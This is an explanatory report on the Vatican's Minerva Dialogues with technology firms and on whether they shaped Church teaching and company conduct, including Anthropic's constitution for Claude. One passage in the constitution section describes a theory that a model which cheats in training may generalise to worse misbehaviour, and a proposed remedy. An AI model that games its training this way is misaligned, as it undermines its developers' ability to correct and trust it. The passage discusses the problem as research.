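*Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) reports that some critics saw the invitation as a papal stamp of approval. Anthropic had much to gain from one because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had trained its models on pirated books. Willison (2026) also quotes a complaint from Corey Quinn about Olah's influence on the text of the encyclical. Quinn wrote that getting the pope to "canonize" a product's technical limitations was "the single greatest act of vendor lobbying I have ever seen".

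Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, welcomed Anthropic's interest in ethics but worried that its presence might lend support to the idea that superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as people can understand what it is thinking. He said that nobody yet knows how to control such systems. Choosing an interpretability researcher as the industry's only speaker could well give the impression that understanding them is enough.

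A Vatican official who briefed reporters on condition of anonymity defended the choice. "You can't invite everyone. We had one place," he said, according to Crux, adding that "you have to dialogue with one". He also said, "We'll take the criticism." Limited space is a fair reason to leave companies out of an event with few speakers, but he was wrong that dialogue has to be with one. McGuire described a two-day session at which he, Tighe and Green talked with Anthropic on one day and with other companies, including OpenAI and Google, on the next. The official also did not explain why the one place had to go to a company.

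Brian Boyd of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had a better defence. He said the invitation was like a papal audience with a head of state, which recognizes the leader's importance without endorsing the leader's actions.

The encyclical supports Boyd's reading. According to Winfield and colleagues, it attacks the concentration of power in private companies and warns that making AI more moral will not be enough while only a handful of people decide what counts as moral. That applies quite directly to Anthropic, which writes a constitution to define Claude's values. The text is unflattering to the company, but it did get warm thanks from the pope and photographs of him greeting Olah, which probably reached many people who will never read the encyclical.

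### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about whether talks change what companies do. McGuire believes that the industry is willing to give up some profit to develop AI properly. Clarence-Smith wrote in early 2026 that the Vatican's warnings had "so far failed to have any impact" on American technology leaders. Evidence that a company changed a product or turned down a contract because of these conversations would support McGuire.

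The two sides also disagree about whether contact with companies softens the Church's criticism of them. Harsh public statements like Leo's are evidence that it does not, but nobody outside the Vatican can see what its officials decided to leave out of such statements.

Even if talks do some good, they may not need to be private. Olah criticized his industry's incentives in front of the pope and the press, so some frankness is possible in public, although he did not name a decision that Anthropic had got wrong. Dulle (2026) reports in *Tech industry workers gather to read Pope Leo's A.I. encyclical* that by November 2026 AI industry insiders had also met at three events to read the encyclical together. Those discussions started from a public text. Privacy is worth its drawbacks only if executives say things at the Minerva Dialogues that they would not say in public, and the participants,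 who know whether this happens, have agreed not to reveal who said what.

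## What evidence there is of influence on Vatican teaching and on companies

Because participants keep the Minerva Dialogues confidential, outsiders can judge their influence only from officials' recollections, Vatican texts and what companies have done since. There is good evidence that the talks helped bring AI to the Vatican's attention. The evidence that they shaped its teaching is much weaker, and nobody has publicly traced a change in a company's conduct to them.

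### Who first raised AI at the Vatican

Paul Tighe told Green in December 2021 that serious interest in AI at the Vatican began with the dialogues, which "really raised the topic" there. He said they had primed the interest of the justice and peace council, whose successor department had just held its own seminar on the subject.

Tighe helps to organize the dialogues, so he might overrate them, but in the same interview he named several other ways AI had come to the Vatican's attention. "AI-talk was rippling around without a clear focus," he said. Communications staff heard about it at the Internet Governance Forum and the International Telecommunication Union, both United Nations bodies, and speakers at technology conferences told them it was the next big thing to think about. The Secretariat of State, which handles the Holy See's diplomacy, saw AI appear on the agendas of UNESCO and the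 Council of Europe. The subject also came through the European business leaders who approached Pope Francis.

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body of scientists who advise the pope, took up AI independently at the urging of its own members. Green's notes to the interview list its conferences on big data in November 2015, on the power and limits of AI a year later, and on robotics and AI in May 2019. Stephen Hawking attended some of the academy's discussions. The first conference was held around the earliest date the Minerva Dialogues could have begun, so the Vatican would probably have started discussing AI around then anyway. But Tighe noted that the academy mostly advises rather than acts, so the dialogues may still have been the first discussions of AI to interest officials who run departments.

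For a June 2025 article, which Fox Business republished, Wall Street Journal reporters spoke to nearly 30 executives, clergymen and others. People familiar with the Minerva meetings told them that the conversation was at first mainly about the promise of digital technology, then turned to worries about political polarization, and that technology leaders talked more about AI as time went by. This does not fit easily with The Atlantic's statement that the group met in 2016 to discuss AI ethics. Perhaps the executives mentioned AI at the start and it became the main subject later. Tighe's office first looked at AI formally in November 2017, which would be consistent with a gradual change.

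### The Rome Call

The best-known agreement between the Vatican and technology companies, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, came from a different office. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, launched it on 28 February 2020. Francis (2023), in *To Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, named Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization as the first signatories. Green's notes also list Italy's innovation ministry among the sponsors.

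Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who then led the academy, told the Journal that Microsoft contacted him in early 2019 to propose a meeting with its president, Brad Smith. Paglia recalled his staff saying, "This guy wants the Vatican's stamp of approval." They also wondered whether Smith's real interest was sales. But Paglia and Smith got on very well and laid the groundwork for the Call together.

The Call is a 12-page pledge with six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Companies that sign it promise not to violate users' privacy or human rights and not to add to discrimination. Cisco has since signed, and Jewish and Muslim delegations joined in January 2023. Google and OpenAI had not signed by June 2025.

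Anyone can compare a signatory's behaviour with the published text of the Rome Call, but participants in the Minerva Dialogues sign nothing, and the public does not know most of their names. The Call is voluntary, though, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment.

No published source says that the Minerva talks led to the Rome Call. The talks may have helped indirectly, since Microsoft's Kevin Scott has attended them and the company had dealt with Vatican officials for years before Smith's visit. The Call is at least as likely to have influenced what Francis told the Minerva participants in 2023. Five of the six values he praised there appear in the Call, and the sixth, equity, is close to the Call's principle of impartiality. But such lists are common in AI ethics, so he could have taken his from elsewhere.

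### From the G7 address to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Francis spoke about AI to the G7 leaders on 14 June 2024. He called the technology "fascinating and terrifying" and argued that people would face a future without hope if machines made the choices about their lives. He also said that nobody should ever let a machine decide to kill a human being. Leo XIV (2026) repeated this point to a group of AI scientists in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. Francis praised the Rome Call by name in the G7 speech, but no published account credits the dialogues with any part of the speech.

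*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence, is more closely connected to the dialogues. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith issued it in January 2025 with the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which organizes the dialogues. Tighe was one of the officials who signed it. The note also cites Francis's 2023 address to the Minerva participants, in which he made human dignity the criterion for judging new technologies.

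The note presents AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, as the bioethicist Michael Baggot explained at a Council on Foreign Relations webinar. It warns that a few companies could gain wealth and power at everyone else's expense, that armies might race to build autonomous weapons, and that children could grow up guided by chatbots.

The citation shows that later Vatican teaching drew on the Minerva address. But Francis wrote or approved that address for the participants, and nothing on record shows that its ideas came from them. Tighe could easily have brought what he heard in the dialogues into the drafting of the note, though nobody has described him doing so.

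In 2021 Tighe thought the Vatican was some way from an encyclical on AI. "You first have to build yourself up," he told Green. Pope Leo signed one, *Magnifica Humanitas*, less than five years later, on 15 May 2026. That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the encyclical on workers' rights that began modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on work, property and justice.

Leo XIV's new encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), runs to about 42,300 words (Schaefer, 2026, *Pope Leo preaches to the Brussels choir*). It begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. It then sets out the principles of Catholic social teaching and applies them to AI.

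Several of its main claims concern human control of AI. Leo argues that AI's future depends on human choices, so people have a duty to guide the technology, change it and sometimes refuse to use it. He wants effective human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He writes that AI must be "disarmed", meaning both freed from the pursuit of domination and kept from making lethal decisions.

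Leo also makes claims about what a person is. He writes that AI systems have no body, do not feel joy or pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. He holds that a person's worth does not depend on what he or she can achieve or produce. He also draws attention to people whose work AI users rarely see, such as miners of rare earth minerals and workers who label violent and sexual material.

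Startmag, an Italian news site, calls the encyclical the "public and mature fruit" of the Vatican's contacts with American technology companies. The order of events fits that description but does not show which ideas came from the contacts. For example, the story of Babel appears in both the encyclical and Francis's address to the Minerva participants, but Francis also used it at another meeting with technology leaders, and any pope might think of it on his own.

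Leo had other reasons to write about AI. It was a big topic among the cardinals who gathered to elect him, according to the Journal. Several Europeans feared that it was crowding out God, and some Africans disliked the industry's demand for their countries' minerals. Two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. He had referred to AI roughly 30 times by the week before the encyclical appeared, according to a count by Religion News Service (2026).

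### Whether access softened the message

The Journal reports that many of Silicon Valley's most powerful executives have flown to Rome over the past decade, hoping to win over the Vatican and possibly to steer its influence on governments. In June 2025, executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, Cohere and Palantir attended a conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance, held partly in the pope's palace.

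The Vatican wanted a binding international treaty on AI. Some chief executives hoped to avoid one, and a number of companies preferred voluntary guidelines. The Journal describes these as general positions and does not report that any executive asked the Vatican to drop the treaty.

The Vatican became less content with voluntary rules as the meetings went on, which suggests that access did not move it towards the companies' position. In 2020 the Academy for Life was sponsoring a voluntary pledge. By late 2023 Francis was calling for a binding treaty and warning of a "technological dictatorship", and in his encyclical Leo calls for more government regulation. According to Schaefer, the European Commission, which already regulates AI, was eager to treat the encyclical as a victory.

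The most detailed report of lobbying is Politico's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026), based on interviews with seven people. On 29 April 2026 Éric Salobir, the priest who founded the dialogues, led a delegation that included policy staff from Google, Amazon and Meta to a brief encounter with the pope. The delegation then spent hours at the French embassy to the Holy See with Paolo Ruffini, the Vatican's top communications official. A French government official responsible for children's policy also took part.

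The subject was child protection, but the discussion soon widened to AI's effects on how people relate to each other. One anonymous participant said some of the executives seemed personally invested while others kept to their talking points. The group later sent a summary to a French minister to inform France's work in the G7. Politico does not report that any company argued for or against binding rules.

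The meeting also took place only sixteen days before Leo signed the encyclical, when most of such a long text was presumably finished. Earlier approaches had a better chance of affecting it. Politico says that businesses, as well as cardinals and experts, contributed to its preparation, but it does not say what the businesses submitted.

This session belonged to a series of closed exchanges that Salobir and the French embassy began in 2024 as the "French AI Observatory in Rome", not to the Minerva Dialogues. Salobir also chairs the executive committee of the Human Technology Foundation, whose members include Google, Palantir and Qualcomm. This gives critics a fair reason to ask whose interests he represents when he brings companies to the Vatican, though it does not prove that he speaks for the foundation's members.

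Governments were also courting the Vatican. In early May the US embassy to the Holy See hosted events on AI and work, where Tighe held a discussion with George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI. An economist who spoke at one of the events told Politico that they were partly meant to show the Vatican that there are "individuals and companies with an ethical approach to AI".

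The encyclical does not read like the product of successful lobbying. Leo attacks the concentration of technological power in private hands, a very unwelcome subject for Google, Amazon and Meta. He also contradicts two of the Church's closest contacts. Salobir compares AI to rain that nobody can stop, but Leo insists that its future is open. Leo also denies that AI systems feel anything, whereas Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the launch, described Claude to The Atlantic as a thinking, feeling entity. An earlier draft may have been harsher, but only the people who worked on it would know.

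Since the encyclical appeared, the Vatican has also taken advice from people who are very critical of the industry. In July it hosted Nobel laureates and specialists at Castel Gandolfo, the papal residence outside Rome, for a meeting on AI and nuclear war. Their final declaration opposed recklessly integrating AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security expert who attended, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the group agreed on the need for guardrails, which would probably require regulation.

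On 30 October the Academy for Life met with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and members of the Vatican's own commission on AI, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. The commission brings several departments together, and Tighe told Green in 2021 that he hoped for this kind of coordination. In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, recalls telling the meeting that he agreed with Russell that AI's current path is "untenable".

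Leo told the group that people already know many of the right principles for AI and that the most urgent need is for institutions to apply them. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways to hold people accountable. These requests go well beyond the Rome Call, which asks companies to apply the principles themselves.

### The Santa Clara meetings and the handbook

A second set of conversations has developed around Santa Clara University, where Green works. He first met Tighe there in April 2019, at a Georgetown University seminar for Chinese and Western scholars. They later gathered two groups, one of scholars from Catholic universities and the other of Catholics in senior technology positions. Brendan McGuire, the Silicon Valley priest, told Crux that he had been involved in monthly meetings with Vatican officials, and in small discussions with individual companies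 over seven to nine years.

Green's university and the Vatican's culture department also set up the Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture (ITEC). In 2023 it published *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies*, a handbook for managers who accept that ethics matters but do not know how to apply it in their daily work. The handbook explains how to make ethical review a regular part of a company's processes and build a culture where engineers raise problems before a product's release.

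Green said at the webinar that some organizations had built these ideas into their work, but he did not name the organizations. He helped write the handbook, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. Even if companies use it widely, that would be a result of the Santa Clara work. Tighe and Green have also both taken part in the Minerva Dialogues and may well have used what they learned there, but neither has said that the handbook came out of the dialogues.

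### Claude's constitution

Anthropic is the company with the best-documented Catholic influence. In January 2026 it published a new version of Claude's constitution. The outside contributors included a priest, a bishop and a theologian, and Politico identifies the priest as McGuire and the bishop as Tighe. Olah told The Atlantic that Catholic thought had informed some of the company's ethical commitments.

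Politico says only that Anthropic's constitution credits the two men. TechCentral.ie's *Tech giants lobbied Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a summary of Politico's article, turns this into a claim that Anthropic had integrated "the Vatican's vision" into the document. The credit does not show which passages the men changed, or whether Anthropic would have written much the same thing without them. They may also have had little time to contribute, since the company's recent Catholic contacts began with an email in October 2025, about three months before the constitution was published.

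McGuire's suggestion about mercy is more specific. Olah has a theory about why a model that gets away with cheating in training can start to misbehave much more seriously. The model may conclude that it is a bad character, because bad characters cheat, and then act like one. McGuire proposed teaching Claude the Catholic view that good people can sin and be forgiven. A model with that view could treat a lapse as a mistake and go back to behaving well. Olah was still considering the idea when The Atlantic published its article.

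This is a good example of a religious idea that might solve an engineering problem, but it is not a result of the Minerva Dialogues. No published account places Olah at a session, and his known Catholic contacts came through other people. The strongest connection is Tighe, who belongs to both circles. The dialogues could plausibly have made him someone AI companies would want to consult, but that would make them only a distant cause.

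The same caution applies to Anthropic's dispute with the US military. The Vatican had warned against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but so had many secular groups, and Olah did not tell The Atlantic that the Church was the reason for Anthropic's position.

### How companies have responded

Many people in the industry have welcomed the encyclical. Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed it by August (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). The readings for industry insiders that Dulle described in November drew people of various religions and none. But endorsing a document or reading it with colleagues requires very little of a company, and neither report shows that a business changed its plans.

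At the July 2026 webinar of the Council on Foreign Relations, the moderator asked Green whether companies listen to the Church. He said that it was "highly variable" and depended on the individuals involved and their company's culture. Some organizations encourage employees to raise ethical problems, while others actively suppress such thinking. Start-ups find it especially hard to make time for ethics because they have to survive each quarter. When respecting human dignity would cost money, he said, "a lot of the times, it just comes down to the bottom line."

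Green has worked with both the Church and the industry for years and would probably like to report success, which makes his doubts somewhat more credible. McGuire is more hopeful, and both could be right about different companies.

The moderator then asked Green what the Church's influence would look like inside a company, and whether it would affect a product or how the company released it. Green cited the handbook and the general benefits of ethical review. He did not mention a product that had changed because of the Minerva Dialogues, although he may know of cases he has promised not to discuss.
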